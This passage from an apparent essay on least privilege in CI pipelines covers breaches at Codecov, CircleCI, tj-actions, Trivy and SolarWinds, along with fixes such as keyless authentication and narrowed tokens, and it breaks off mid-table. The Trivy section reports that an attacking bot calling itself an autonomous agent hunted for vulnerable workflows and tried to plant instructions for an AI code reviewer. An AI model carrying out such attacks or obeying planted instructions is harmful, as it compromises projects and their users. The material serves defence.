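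Roles like Capital One's were still common five years after the breach. Datadog's 2024 data showed that fewer than 1% of AWS machines had administrator privileges, but 17.6% had excessive access to data, such as permission to list and read every bucket in the account.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, which found that cloud identities use only 1% of the permissions they hold. The paper mentions this figure in passing and does not give the vendor's method or the period covered, so the figure is better treated as a sign that excess permissions are widespread than as a precise measurement.

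The percentage of its permissions that a program uses is a poor measure of how dangerous those permissions are. A program with the "s3:*" entry, which grants 106 actions, uses just under 1% of its permissions if it only reads files. If its administrator removed the other 105 actions, it would use 100%, but it could still read every file in every bucket. Capital One's intruder needed only that ability once the bucket names were known.

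## Stored secrets in CI: Codecov and CircleCI

A cloud metadata service gives temporary credentials only to software on that cloud's own machines. CI jobs often run elsewhere, on the machines of a CI provider such as GitHub or CircleCI, and many have to log in to a customer's cloud to install a new version of a program. For years, they usually did this with a stored key. As GitHub's *OpenID Connect* explains, the customer creates a password or token in the cloud and saves a copy with the CI provider as a "secret", which the job presents every time it runs.

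Jobs commonly receive their secrets as environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to the programs it starts. A job consists of steps, such as fetching the code, running the tests and uploading a report. If a developer sets a variable for the whole job, every step can read it, including steps that run other people's software. A tool that only uploads test reports can then read the key to the company's cloud. The CI provider also stores all its customers' secrets in its databases.

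### The altered Codecov script

Codecov's software shows developers how much of their code their tests run. In early 2021, many customers sent Codecov their results with the Bash Uploader, a script that their CI jobs downloaded from Codecov's site and ran. Anyone who could change the script on the site could therefore run commands inside those jobs.

An attacker was able to overwrite the script in Codecov's storage by using a key that Codecov had accidentally published. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) traces the key to a container image that the company offered to customers who ran Codecov on their own servers. Docker, the tool that built the image, assembles images in layers, and an intermediate layer still contained the key, which was for one of Codecov's Google Cloud service accounts.

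The attacker added a single line, which Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) reproduces. The line sent the address of the customer's repository and the values of all the environment variables to a server outside Codecov. It timed out after half a second and ignored any error, so the customer's build continued as usual.

The script was first altered on January 31, 2021. Codecov counted 108 separate periods over the next two months when the malicious version was live. On April 1 a customer calculated the script's checksum, a short code derived from a file's contents, and found that it did not match the one on GitHub. Customers could have made this comparison all along, but Codecov admitted that it had not properly documented how to do it.

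Codecov repaired the script immediately but did not tell its customers until April 15, saying it had needed time to investigate. During those two weeks, any stolen key still worked unless its owner happened to replace it.

Investigators said the attackers had gained access to hundreds of customers' networks, according to Reuters' *Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites* (2021). The Record, a security news site, counted only four companies that had said so publicly by mid-May: HashiCorp, Confluent, Twilio and Rapid7. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, since a company could have lost credentials without announcing it or even knowing.

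The companies that did report harm described similar attacks, in which a stolen credential gave access to source code that contained something else of value. The security company Rapid7 (2021) had used the script on only one CI server, for internal tools. The intruder got into some of the repositories for those tools, which held more credentials, as well as security alert data about some customers. At Twilio (2021), which provides calling and messaging services, the attacker used an exposed token to copy repositories, one of which contained a small number of customers' email addresses. The Japanese marketplace Mercari (2021) lost some of its source code and found that 27,927 records had been exposed.

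HashiCorp, which makes software for managing cloud systems, had stored the private key it used to sign its download checksums in its CI variables (HashiCorp, 2021). Someone with that key could have made a tampered download pass the customer's signature check. HashiCorp found no evidence of misuse, but it had to revoke the key, re-sign its existing releases and update its product Terraform, which checks these signatures automatically.

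How much a customer could lose depended on which secrets the script could read. The volunteers behind Twisted, a Python networking library, had given their package-publishing token only to the step that published packages. Roiban (2021), in *Codecov.io security incident*, pointed this out to the project's mailing list, though he thought the script could still have used the temporary token that GitHub gives every job. A maintainer replaced the publishing token anyway. Limiting a secret to one step takes almost no work, and it would also have protected HashiCorp's signing key, provided the signing step did not also run the uploader.

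Some customers may have been exposed through credentials they no longer needed. Coalition, a cyber-insurance company, had already stopped using Codecov, but GitHub warned it that a token Codecov had used to read Coalition's repositories might have leaked.

Codecov revoked the stolen key, replaced its other production keys and rebuilt its public images without the leftover layers. It also set up alerts for any change to the script and released a new, signed uploader. Replacing the keys was difficult because the company struggled to establish when each one was created, where it was used and how to revoke it, so it built its own tool to track them. These were sensible repairs on Codecov's side. A signature helps customers detect a tampered uploader, but an uploader with a valid signature can still read every variable they expose to it.

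### Travis CI and CircleCI

Travis CI, another CI provider, accidentally exposed secrets later in 2021. Outsiders usually propose changes to a public project from their own copy, called a fork. A CI system can test these changes, but it should not give the project's secrets to a stranger's code. Travis CI gave secrets to such code in some builds between September 3 and 10. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-41077* (2021), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, someone could fork a public repository and print its secrets during a build.

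*Travis CI Security Incident* (Becker, 2021) describes how conda-forge, a community that packages software, discovered the problem. Builds of outsiders' changes had started publishing files to conda-forge's download channel, which they could do only with its credentials. The incident exposed the tokens of about 70 of its package repositories, though Becker knew of no attack that used them.

The CircleCI breach was more serious because the intruder copied secrets from the provider's own databases. According to CircleCI's incident report (2023), malware infected an engineer's laptop on December 16, 2022, and the antivirus software missed it. The engineer had logged in with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The malware stole the session cookie, a token the browser stores to keep the user logged in, so the intruder could act as the engineer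 from another computer without the password or the second proof.

The engineer's regular duties included creating access tokens for production systems, so the intruder could create them too. On December 22 the intruder copied customers' environment variables, tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted the stored data, but the intruder extracted the encryption keys from a running program that needed them to do its work. The encryption therefore gave no protection against someone with access to that program.

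A customer reported suspicious activity on December 29, and by January 4 CircleCI had worked out what had happened. That day it emailed its customers, telling them to immediately replace "any and all secrets stored in CircleCI", as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *CircleCI’s unnoticed holiday security breach* (2023). By then, the intruder had held the secrets for almost two weeks.

Such a broad instruction was justified because CircleCI could not tell which secrets the intruder had used. Many of the secrets opened systems run by other companies, and any sign of misuse would be in those companies' logs. Fewer than five customers had reported unauthorized access when CircleCI published its account, but others may not have noticed or reported it. CircleCI could revoke its own tokens, and it worked with GitHub and Atlassian to replace the tokens that connected it to customers' code, but only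 the customers could change their database passwords and cloud keys.

For some of them this took months. HashiCorp (2023) had to replace three more signing keys, again without any evidence of misuse. It revoked the Windows key on January 5, but revoking its Apple certificate would have stopped the Mac software signed with it from running. So HashiCorp left the old certificate valid until April 24, four months after the theft, to give users time to download newly signed versions. It was prepared to revoke the certificate sooner if it suspected misuse.

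CircleCI limited production access to very few employees and required extra authentication from them. It also advised customers to use keyless authentication wherever they could, instead of storing long-lived credentials with CircleCI.

### How keyless authentication works

GitHub (2021) announced keyless authentication for its CI jobs in October 2021, six months after Codecov's disclosure. The method uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. The customer first creates a role in the cloud and attaches a trust rule that specifies which jobs may use it. The exchange then has four steps.

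1. The job asks GitHub for a signed statement of its identity, which includes the repository and usually the branch it is running from.
2. The job sends this statement to the cloud provider.
3. The cloud provider checks GitHub's signature and compares the statement with the trust rule.
4. If they match, the cloud provider returns a short-lived credential with the role's permissions.

The CI provider no longer stores a key to the customer's cloud, so an intruder who copied its databases, as one did at CircleCI, would not find one. Security now depends heavily on the key the provider uses to sign the statements, because a thief with that key could impersonate any customer's job. But recovery would be much easier, since the provider could replace the key without asking every customer to hunt for passwords.

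The trust rule determines how much protection the customer gets. GitHub's guide gives an example for AWS with two conditions. The audience, meaning the service the statement is intended for, must be the AWS service that issues temporary credentials. The subject, the text that identifies the job, must be exactly `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/octo-branch`. This rule accepts only jobs from the branch octo-branch of the organization octo-org's repository octo-repo.

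A developer can loosen the rule by ending the subject with an asterisk and telling AWS to treat the asterisk as a wildcard that matches any text. The table shows which jobs each version accepts.

| Where the job comes from | Exact subject | `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:*` | `repo:octo-org/*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| octo-repo, on octo-branch | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| octo-repo, on any other branch | refused | accepted | accepted |
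| Another repository in octo-org | refused | refused | accepted |
| A repository in another organization | refused | refused | refused |

Suppose the role can update the company's live website, and the company requires a second person to review every change to octo-branch. The exact rule gives the role only to jobs that run reviewed code. The first wildcard lets an employee, or someone who has stolen an employee's login, use the role without review by creating a new branch and writing a workflow there. The wider wildcard also covers every other repository in the organization, including forgotten experiments, so an intruder can pick the one with the weakest protection.

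Developers have a practical reason to write such rules. The subject changes form when a job runs for a pull request (a proposed change) or for a named environment such as "production". Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, explains that AWS rules could not require both a specific branch and a specific environment using the subject alone, so developers often used a wildcard. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* calls the single-repository wildcard extremely common and the organization-wide one even more common, though it gives no figures.

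Leaving out the subject condition is worse still, because the audience is normally the same for every GitHub job that logs in to AWS. A rule that checks only the audience therefore accepts jobs from strangers' repositories. GitHub warns customers to set at least one condition that keeps untrusted repositories out. According to trackr.live's *The Missing sub Condition*, AWS had begun rejecting new GitHub rules without a subject condition by early 2026, but it did not change existing ones.

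### GitHub's change to the identity string

Even the exact rule had a weakness, because it identified the organization and repository only by name. If octo-org gave up its name, someone else could register it and create a repository called octo-repo. GitHub would then issue statements with the old subject to the new owner's jobs, and any cloud role that still trusted that subject would let those jobs in.

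GitHub (2026) addressed this by adding permanent ID numbers to the subject, as in `repo:octo-org@123/octo-repo@456`. A new owner of the name gets a different number, so the old rule no longer matches.

The first version of this repair, released in April 2026, was flawed because it joined the name and the number with a hyphen, which GitHub also allows inside names. A researcher at BoostSecurity had a test organization called boguscorp, whose ID was 124409894, and registered a second one named "boguscorp-124409894". The second organization's old-format subject could be identical to the first one's new-format subject, so a cloud provider comparing the text could not tell them apart. An attacker could have registered a similar name for a well-known company and waited for that company to switch to the new format. GitHub withdrew the feature after about a day, and BoostSecurity knew of no one who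 had been harmed. The later version uses the @ sign, which GitHub does not allow in organization or repository names.

Repositories created, renamed or transferred after July 15, 2026, get the new format automatically. All others keep the old format unless someone opts in. Switching requires care because the cloud's trust rule has to change too. The UK Ministry of Justice's *OIDC immutable subjects* tells the ministry's teams to review their Azure deployments before turning on the new format widely. As with Google's default accounts and AWS's metadata service, the safer setting reached new systems first.

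### Malicious code inside the job

Keyless authentication would not have stopped Codecov's altered script from stealing a credential. GitHub notes that once the cloud provider issues a credential, every step in the job can use it. If a job logged in to the cloud before running the script, the script could have sent the temporary credential to the attacker along with everything else it took.

The attacker would have had much less time to use a stolen temporary credential. GitHub says the credential expires when the job ends, but the cloud provider sets the actual expiry time, so a copy may outlast a short job. The script also ran with every build, and a busy project may build dozens of times a day. Whenever the malicious version was live, the attacker could have collected a fresh credential from each build, as Capital One's intruder could from the metadata service.

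A customer can reduce this risk by splitting the work into two jobs. One runs the tests and uploads the coverage report but has no permission to log in to the cloud, and the other deploys the program without running the uploader. Giving the deployment job a narrow role limits the damage if malicious code gets into it anyway.

This exchange also can't replace every secret. A cloud role can't replace HashiCorp's Apple certificate, for example, or a password for a service that doesn't accept OIDC. Some package registries do accept a similar exchange, called trusted publishing.

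### Adoption and old keys

In November 2026 Datadog published figures on how its customers' GitHub jobs log in to the three largest clouds.

| Cloud | Only keyless | Keyless and stored keys | Only stored keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

The percentages are shares of organizations, not of jobs. Datadog identified jobs by GitHub's network addresses, so it probably missed many that companies ran on their own machines. The trend for AWS is encouraging, with the fully keyless share up from 37% in 2024 and 45% in 2025. For Azure, 57% of organizations use at least some keyless authentication, but most of them also still use stored keys, and an intruder needs only one working key.

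Old keys make up a growing share of the keys still active on AWS and Google Cloud. Among AWS users with an active access key, the share whose key was more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. For Google Cloud service accounts, it rose from about 17% to 29%. For Microsoft's equivalent, it fell to about 13% after peaking at about 17% in 2024. These figures cover all keys, including many unrelated to CI.

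The rising share of old keys in AWS and Google Cloud suggests that organizations are better at avoiding new keys than at deleting existing ones. One likely reason, based on Codecov's experience, is that an administrator who can't find out where a key is used can't safely delete it. The number of old keys may not have grown, because their share also rises when organizations create fewer new keys for pipelines that are now keyless.

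## The GitHub Actions job token and pull requests from strangers

Keyless authentication replaces the keys that a CI job uses on other companies' systems. A job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service, also gets a token for GitHub itself, called GITHUB_TOKEN. GitHub creates a new token for each job and cancels it when the job ends, so nobody has to store or replace it. That was already an improvement on the keys that Codecov's attacker collected. But for more than two years after GitHub introduced Actions in late 2018, the token could by default write to almost everything in the repository, including the code, so even a workflow that only greeted new contributors had that access.

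Jobs for pull requests from forks were an exception and always got a read-only token, because they run code from people the project may not know.

### Narrowing the token

In April 2021 GitHub let developers list the permissions they wanted, either for a whole workflow or for a single job. The token gets no access to anything the list leaves out. For the workflow that labels each new issue, the developer needs only two lines:

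```
permissions:
  issues: write
```

A workflow that builds and tests the program needs `contents: read` instead. The table compares both with the old default.

| Permission | Before, for any workflow | Labeling workflow, after | Build-and-test workflow, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| contents (code and releases) | write | none | read |
| issues | write | write | none |
| pull-requests | write | none | none |
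| packages | write | none | none |
| deployments | write | none | none |
| the five others | write | none | none |

If malicious code got into the labeling job under the old default, it could change the program that users download. With the two added lines, it could use the job's token only to tamper with the issues.

Developers had to add those lines themselves, because GitHub kept read and write access as the default. Administrators could choose a read-only default for a repository or organization. In February 2023 GitHub called the old default "too permissive" and switched to a read-only token for new enterprises, new independent organizations and new repositories on personal accounts. (An enterprise is a company account that can contain several organizations.) Existing enterprises, organizations and repositories kept their settings.

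New repositories in an organization inherit the organization's setting, and new organizations in an enterprise inherit the enterprise's. So a company that joined GitHub in 2019 and never changed the setting still gives a write token to jobs in a repository it creates today. Google's change to its default accounts left a similar gap.

GitHub later acknowledged that many workflows still had full write access they didn't need, and that removing it could break workflows that "just work". Developers can easily miss a permission in a complex workflow, which may call several outside modules and take different steps when something fails. GitHub released a tool that records a workflow's requests to GitHub during a run and recommends the smallest set of permissions that would have covered them. A companion tool combines results from several runs. Like the logs used to narrow a cloud role, these records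 may not include a permission that a workflow rarely needs.

### What the 99.8% figure counts

Few developers used the new setting at first. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and reported that 99.8% had too much privilege. It found the permissions setting in about 900 workflow files and counted all the rest as over-privileged, because a workflow without the setting got the default, which was then read and write access.

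The figure therefore shows how many developers had left the default alone. The study did not observe what any workflow did with its token, so it could not measure how many permissions the workflows did not need. Koishybayev and colleagues argue from principle that a CI system should be able to read code and write deployments but should rarely need to change the code.

Some of the workflows the researchers counted probably needed write access. The researchers found repositories by searching for activity from GitHub's automation account, which favors projects whose workflows write something back. Their test would also miss repositories where an administrator had made the token read-only, since that setting isn't in the workflow file. They stopped collecting data in July 2021, about three months after the permissions setting came out.

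Even so, the study is good evidence of how much the default matters. Developers chose the permissions for about 900 workflows, and made 62% of them read-only. GitLab, a competing site, did not let CI jobs write to a project's code unless a developer set up a separate key, so its customers had the safer arrangement by default.

A developer can pass a secret to just one step of a job, as Twisted did with its publishing token. But Koishybayev and colleagues also found that GitHub's runners kept every secret the job used in a folder that all its steps could read. GitHub told them that this was intentional at the time and that it planned to restrict access. Limiting a secret to one step protects it from a script like Codecov's in another step, which copied only environment variables, but not from malicious code that searches the rest of the machine. Putting the secret in a separate job is safer,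 because each job on GitHub's own runners starts on a new virtual machine.

In April 2025, GitHub released a scanner for workflow files that detects missing permissions settings and other faults (GitHub, 2025). During its preview, the scanner flagged more than 800,000 potential vulnerabilities in 158,000 repositories, although many of those may be harmless.

### Pull requests that run with the project's secrets

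When a stranger proposes a change from a fork, GitHub can start a workflow on the pull_request event. The job runs the stranger's code, and possibly the stranger's version of the workflow file, with a read-only token and, by default, no secrets. With this access the job can run the tests, but it can't label the pull request or produce a coverage report that requires a login to a private package registry.

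GitHub created a second event, pull_request_target, for work of this kind. It triggers the project's own copy of the workflow, which gets the project's secrets and a token that may have write access. A stranger can start the job but can't edit its instructions, so a workflow that only applies a label is reasonably safe.

The workflow becomes dangerous when it checks out the proposed change, which copies the stranger's files onto the runner, and then runs any of them. Test suites and build scripts are programs, so even a workflow that only runs the tests is running code the stranger wrote, with access to the project's token and secrets. GitHub (2026) says this mistake, known as a "pwn request" after hacker slang for taking something over, has been the root cause of multiple supply-chain incidents. The workflow is a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler, except that the stranger supplies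 a whole program rather than just a file name.

The mistake is to give a workflow secrets and also run a stranger's code in it. Each looks harmless separately, because a project may need secrets to report on a proposal and needs to test the proposed code. Developers can also run the stranger's code without realizing it. The workflow that exposed the Trivy project in 2026 included a comment that code from the pull request was "never executed", according to *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026). But one step used a helper module stored in the repository, and by then the runner was using the stranger's copy of the repository, which included their version of the helper.

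Koishybayev and colleagues found pull_request_target in 8,874 workflows, or about 2% of their sample. That count includes harmless uses, but an attacker needs only one unsafe workflow in a valuable project.

The usual fix is to split the work into two workflows. The first tests the proposed code without access to secrets and saves the results. The second uses the secrets to publish those results, without running any of the stranger's code. It must still treat the results as untrusted text, because the stranger's code produced them.

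### tj-actions and the movable tag

Outside code also gets into jobs through ready-made modules that GitHub calls actions. A workflow can use an action from anyone's public repository by naming the repository and a version. The version is usually a tag, a label such as "v45" that the action's owner can move to different code at any time. A workflow can instead name a commit hash, an identifier computed from the exact contents, which the owner can't move to different code. Koishybayev and colleagues found that only 1% of references to third-party actions used a hash, while 79% used a tag and 20% used a branch, which changes even more often.

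In March 2025 an attacker compromised tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists which files a change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it (Schneier, 2025, *Critical GitHub Attack*). The attacker pointed the tags v1 through v45.0.7 at a malicious commit (Tenable, *CVE-2025-30066*). Workflows that named any of those tags ran the new code without any change to their own files. The code printed their secrets in the build logs, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

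The security company StepSecurity noticed the attack because one of its monitored jobs contacted an unexpected address. Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack* (2025) quotes the company's estimate that the incident began at about 16:00 UTC on March 14. GitHub removed the action 22 hours later, according to BeyondMachines (2025). StepSecurity found no evidence that the code sent the secrets to a remote server, but the code didn't need to, because the secrets were already in public logs.

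Estimates of the damage vary widely. SC Media reported that more than 23,000 repositories had leaked their secrets, but that is the number of repositories that used the action. A reader who commented on Schneier's post quoted an estimate of 218 repositories, or about 1% of users. The lower figure is more plausible, though its source is weak. A repository leaked secrets only if its workflow ran during those hours and had secrets to print, and outsiders could see them only if the log was public. The job tokens in the logs were also nearly useless to attackers, because GitHub cancels them when the job ends. The lasting damage came from stored credentials such as AWS keys and personal access tokens.

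A personal access token is a stored credential that lets its holder act for a GitHub account, often in many repositories and for months at a time. The attack on tj-actions began with one that, according to a maintainer, belonged to the project's bot account. BeyondMachines reported that nobody yet knew how the attacker had obtained it. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), warned that reviewdog, another family of actions, had suffered a related compromise three days before the tj-actions attack. The tj-actions maintainers revoked the token, reduced permissions and said they would stop using personal access tokens in all their projects.

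### How Trivy lost its releases

Between February 21 and March 2, 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public repositories for workflows that ran strangers' input with privileges. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the account opened more than a dozen pull requests against at least seven repositories, including some owned by Microsoft and Datadog. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) lists eight repositories because it includes a second one from Datadog. In one project, the bot tried to give instructions to an AI code reviewer, which refused to follow them.

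The account described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cohen thinks a person was directing it. The speed of the attempts suggests automation, with 11 seconds between copying one repository and sending the first change. But someone had also started the account's own workflows by hand ten times, in four sessions. The times would fit late evenings and daytime working hours in the Americas, though Cohen has little confidence in the location. Whether the attacker was an AI agent or a person made little difference to the projects it attacked, because their workflows would have run the same code for a human stranger.

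Two of the attacks show how much the type of credential matters. In awesome-go, a popular list of software for the Go programming language, the bot edited a script that checks the quality of proposals. The workflow ran the edited script, which sent the job token to the attacker. The token let the attacker change code and merge pull requests, but only in that repository and for a short time. Cohen could not determine whether the attacker used it before it expired.

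Trivy, a widely used program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities, fared much worse. Its API Diff Check workflow had contained the pull_request_target mistake since October 2025 and had access to a personal access token belonging to the project's service account, aqua-bot. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) found that at least 33 workflows across the organization used the token, and inferred from its name, ORG_REPO_TOKEN, that it worked in all the organization's repositories. Aqua has not published the token's exact permissions.

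The best timeline comes from the maintainers' audit logs, which Robert's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* (2026) relays. All times are UTC.

- February 27, 00:18: an account that GitHub has since deleted opened a pull request and closed it at once, which started the workflow.
- February 27, 12:01: someone began using the stolen token.
- February 28, 03:17: hackerbot-claw opened its own pull request.
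- March 1, 00:14: a script began deleting every release from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1.
- March 1, 00:27: the attacker renamed the repository and put an empty one in its place.

In this timeline, the token had already been in use for 15 hours when, according to some early reports, hackerbot-claw stole it on February 28. The maintainers believe the same attacker controlled both accounts. Counts of the deleted releases also differ, with Cohen giving 97 and ARMO (2026) giving 178. The range of version numbers is more reliable because it comes from the project itself.

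CI jobs in other projects that downloaded Trivy from its releases page stopped working. The attacker also published a tampered version of Trivy's code editor extension. The maintainers found no changes to the source code and restored the repository the same evening.

Narrowing the job token would not have prevented any of this. The permissions setting applies only to GITHUB_TOKEN, and the attacker used a different credential that the workflow had access to. That credential stayed valid for the two days between the theft and the deletions, whereas a job token would have expired within minutes or hours. Developers store such tokens because the job token works only in its own repository, and a job that has to update a second repository needs something else. A narrow default therefore protects only the workflows that never needed more access, and the stored token can have far more authority than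 the job token ever had.

The flaw was also easy to find. BoostSecurity's scanner detected it on November 29, 2025, three months before the theft, and the open-source version would have too.

Datadog, by contrast, deployed fixes within nine hours of an attack on one of its repositories, according to Sharma. It allowed only members to start the vulnerable workflow and made the job token read-only in eight workflow files. In *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, Robinson (2026) recommended that open-source projects in general take the same measures and separate testing from release work.

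### The second attack on Trivy

Trivy's maintainers replaced their credentials after March 1, but not all at once. Their advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), says this took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets. Replacing credentials one at a time fails if an old one that still works can be used to read the new ones. The safe order is to revoke all the old credentials first, although this stops the project's automation until someone sets up the new ones.

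On March 19 someone used the surviving access to publish a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4, which stayed up for about three hours. The attacker also repeated the tj-actions method, moving 76 of the 77 tags of trivy-action, which runs Trivy in other projects' workflows, to malicious code. That code searched the runner's memory for secrets and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected. Code that reads the runner's memory can take secrets meant for other steps of the same job, a weakness Koishybayev and colleagues reported in 2022.

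Projects that named a recent trivy-action commit by its hash were safe. An older hash did not always help, because versions from before April 2025 fetched another action, setup-trivy, by its tag, and the attacker had moved those tags too. The one trivy-action tag that survived, 0.35.0, belonged to a release that the maintainers had made immutable with a GitHub feature they turned on in early March. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) also suggests another reason, that the tag already pointed to the code the attacker was building on, which made it awkward to replace.

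Three days later the attacker used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions through Docker Hub, a site for distributing container images. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion* (2026), the maintainer itaysk announced that the project had reset every credential and tightened access, and apologized for the failure to protect its supply chain.

### What GitHub changed

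GitHub had begun to tighten pull_request_target before the Trivy attack. A pull request's author chooses which of the project's branches to target, and GitHub used to run that branch's copy of the workflow. A project could fix the workflow on its main branch and still be exposed through an old branch that nobody had updated. Since December 8, 2025, GitHub has instead run the copy on the default branch, normally the main one (GitHub, *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). A fix there now applies whichever branch a pull request targets, but the change didn't help Trivy, because nobody had fixed its workflow.

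In March 2026 GitHub (2026) published a plan for further changes, citing tj-actions and trivy-action among its reasons. Several of the changes arrived in June. The most direct was to GitHub's checkout action, which most workflows use to copy code onto the runner. By default, version 7 will not fetch a fork's proposed code in a pull_request_target workflow or in a workflow that a pull request starts indirectly. A developer who needs the old behavior must add a setting called `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, a name that reviewers are unlikely to overlook.

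This default would have stopped the awesome-go attack, because that workflow used the checkout action in the way version 7 refuses. A similar attack on the Akri project would still have worked, because the bot started the workflow by posting a comment. GitHub says the new check doesn't cover workflows started by comments, or workflows that fetch a stranger's code with an ordinary command instead of the checkout action.

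GitHub also added the check to older versions of the action, after postponing the original date of July 16. By August, workflows that named a major version such as "v4" had received it automatically, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. Developers who had followed the advice to name an exact commit by its hash, which protects against moved tags, had to install the safer version themselves. Keeping the hash is still better, because an update tool can propose new hashes for a person to review.

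Caches needed a separate fix, because narrowing the job token did not remove write access to the cache, which was separate from the permissions developers could list. A cache stores files, such as downloaded libraries, so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. Workflows on the default branch shared a cache, and even those that strangers could start could write to it. An attacker who controlled a job with no valuable secrets could leave a malicious file there and wait for the release workflow to load it. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* describes the change, which lets jobs that outsiders can start read the default branch's cache but not write to it.

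Other controls require an administrator to act. By default, anyone with write access to a repository can start its workflows. GitHub (2026) introduced rules that limit which people and events can trigger them, and an organization can use these rules to forbid pull_request_target. Administrators can first use a trial mode that shows which runs the rules would have blocked. GitHub also began holding suspicious runs in public repositories until an owner approves them.

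The table lists the main changes and their status in late September 2026, based on GitHub's summer list of completed work (GitHub, 2026) and its later changelog entries.

| Change | Status | What a project has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow comes from the default branch | in force since December 2025 | nothing |
| Checkout refuses a fork's code | in force since June 2026, later for older versions | update if it names an exact version |
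| Read-only cache for jobs outsiders can start | in force since June 2026 | nothing |
| Rules on who and what may start a workflow | available to all | write the rules |
| Network firewall for runners | technical preview in summer, logging only | join the preview |
| Locking of all actions to exact commits | planned, no release announced | wait |
| Scoped secrets | planned, no release announced | wait |
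| Separate permission to manage secrets | planned, no release announced | wait |

The firewall, which is unfinished, will eventually block connections to addresses that an organization has not approved. This would make it harder to send stolen secrets out of a job, but it would not have hidden the secrets in the tj-actions logs. Locking, also unfinished, would record the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including actions that other actions fetch. That would close the gap that exposed users of older trivy-action hashes.

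Scoped secrets come closest to addressing the cause of the Trivy takeover. GitHub currently stores secrets for a repository or an organization, but plans to tie each one to particular branches, environments or workflows. Trivy's maintainers could then have limited their powerful token to the workflows that published releases, and API Diff Check would not have received it. They would still have had to decide which of the 33 workflows needed that token and give the others one with fewer permissions.

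## Build and release systems: SolarWinds and npm

Publishing a release affects more people than almost anything else a CI job does. People install new versions of a program without reading the code because they trust the publisher, so anyone who can publish under that publisher's name can run code on their machines. Trivy's attacker got this ability by stealing credentials. The intruders who broke into SolarWinds, which sells network management software, altered a program while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed and released it as usual.

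### How the intruders altered Orion

The program was Orion, which monitors a customer's network. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security company that helped investigate, describes the malware the intruders left on a build server. Every second, the malware checked whether the server was compiling anything. When the server began to build Orion, the malware replaced one source file with an altered copy, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. It made the swap only if the original was the exact version the intruders expected, because a mismatch could break the build, which would have made the developers look for the cause.

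The altered file contained a backdoor, which is hidden code that lets an outsider control the machine it runs on. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders never changed the company's source code repository, so a developer reviewing it would have found nothing wrong. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* concludes that they probably inserted the backdoor before the final stages of the build, which include digital signing. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. Orion's signature was valid because the backdoor was already in the file when SolarWinds signed it.

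The intruders had been inside SolarWinds for at least nine months when they first tested the method in October 2019. They put the backdoor into versions released between March and June 2020, and the attack became public that December.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. Five months after the discovery, SolarWinds estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers had never installed the download, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the intruders. SolarWinds based its estimate on a sample of internet address lookups and had an interest in reporting a low number. But four US security agencies had published a similar assessment in January, in their *Joint Statement* (FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA, 2021). They believed that far fewer than 18,000 customers had suffered further intrusion, and had identified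 fewer than ten government agencies among them.

The four agencies described the operation as intelligence gathering, and SecurityWeek reported that the United States later attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Spies had good reason to limit themselves to a few valuable targets. As with Code Red, the attackers used only a small part of their access. A more destructive group could have damaged thousands of networks with the same update.

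### Making one build server insufficient

A build server has to read the source code and write the finished program, so SolarWinds could not remove those permissions. Instead, it changed the process so that an intruder who controlled one build server could no longer get an altered program released. At first, it built its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compared the results, so an intruder would have had to make the same change in all three.

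This comparison works best if untampered builds are identical. Ordinary builds often differ slightly, for example because the compiler records the time, and these harmless differences can look like tampering. In *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development*, SolarWinds reports that it changed how it compiles its products so that the same source code always produces the same file.

The newer system also creates a machine for each task and destroys it afterwards. The malware on the old build server restarted whenever the server rebooted, but on a disposable machine it would have disappeared after one task. SolarWinds now signs a record of each build step and checks the records before release. A second environment, with no internet connection and only a few authorized staff, validates the build, and a third scans the program for security problems. This is the company's own description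 of its design, so it is weak evidence of how well the system works.

Companies can assess their build systems against SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open standard. It relies on provenance, a record of which system built a package, from which repository and with which workflow. At build level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. A stranger who publishes an imitation of a company's package can't produce a signed record that names the company's repository, so customers who check the records can reject the imitation.

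Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing key. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes this as trusting the build platform instead of each developer who uses it. These requirements might not have protected SolarWinds, where the intruders controlled the build server. A record of the Orion build could have correctly named the repository and the server even though the finished program contained a backdoor.

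| Measure | What an intruder can no longer do | What an intruder might still do |
|---|---|---|
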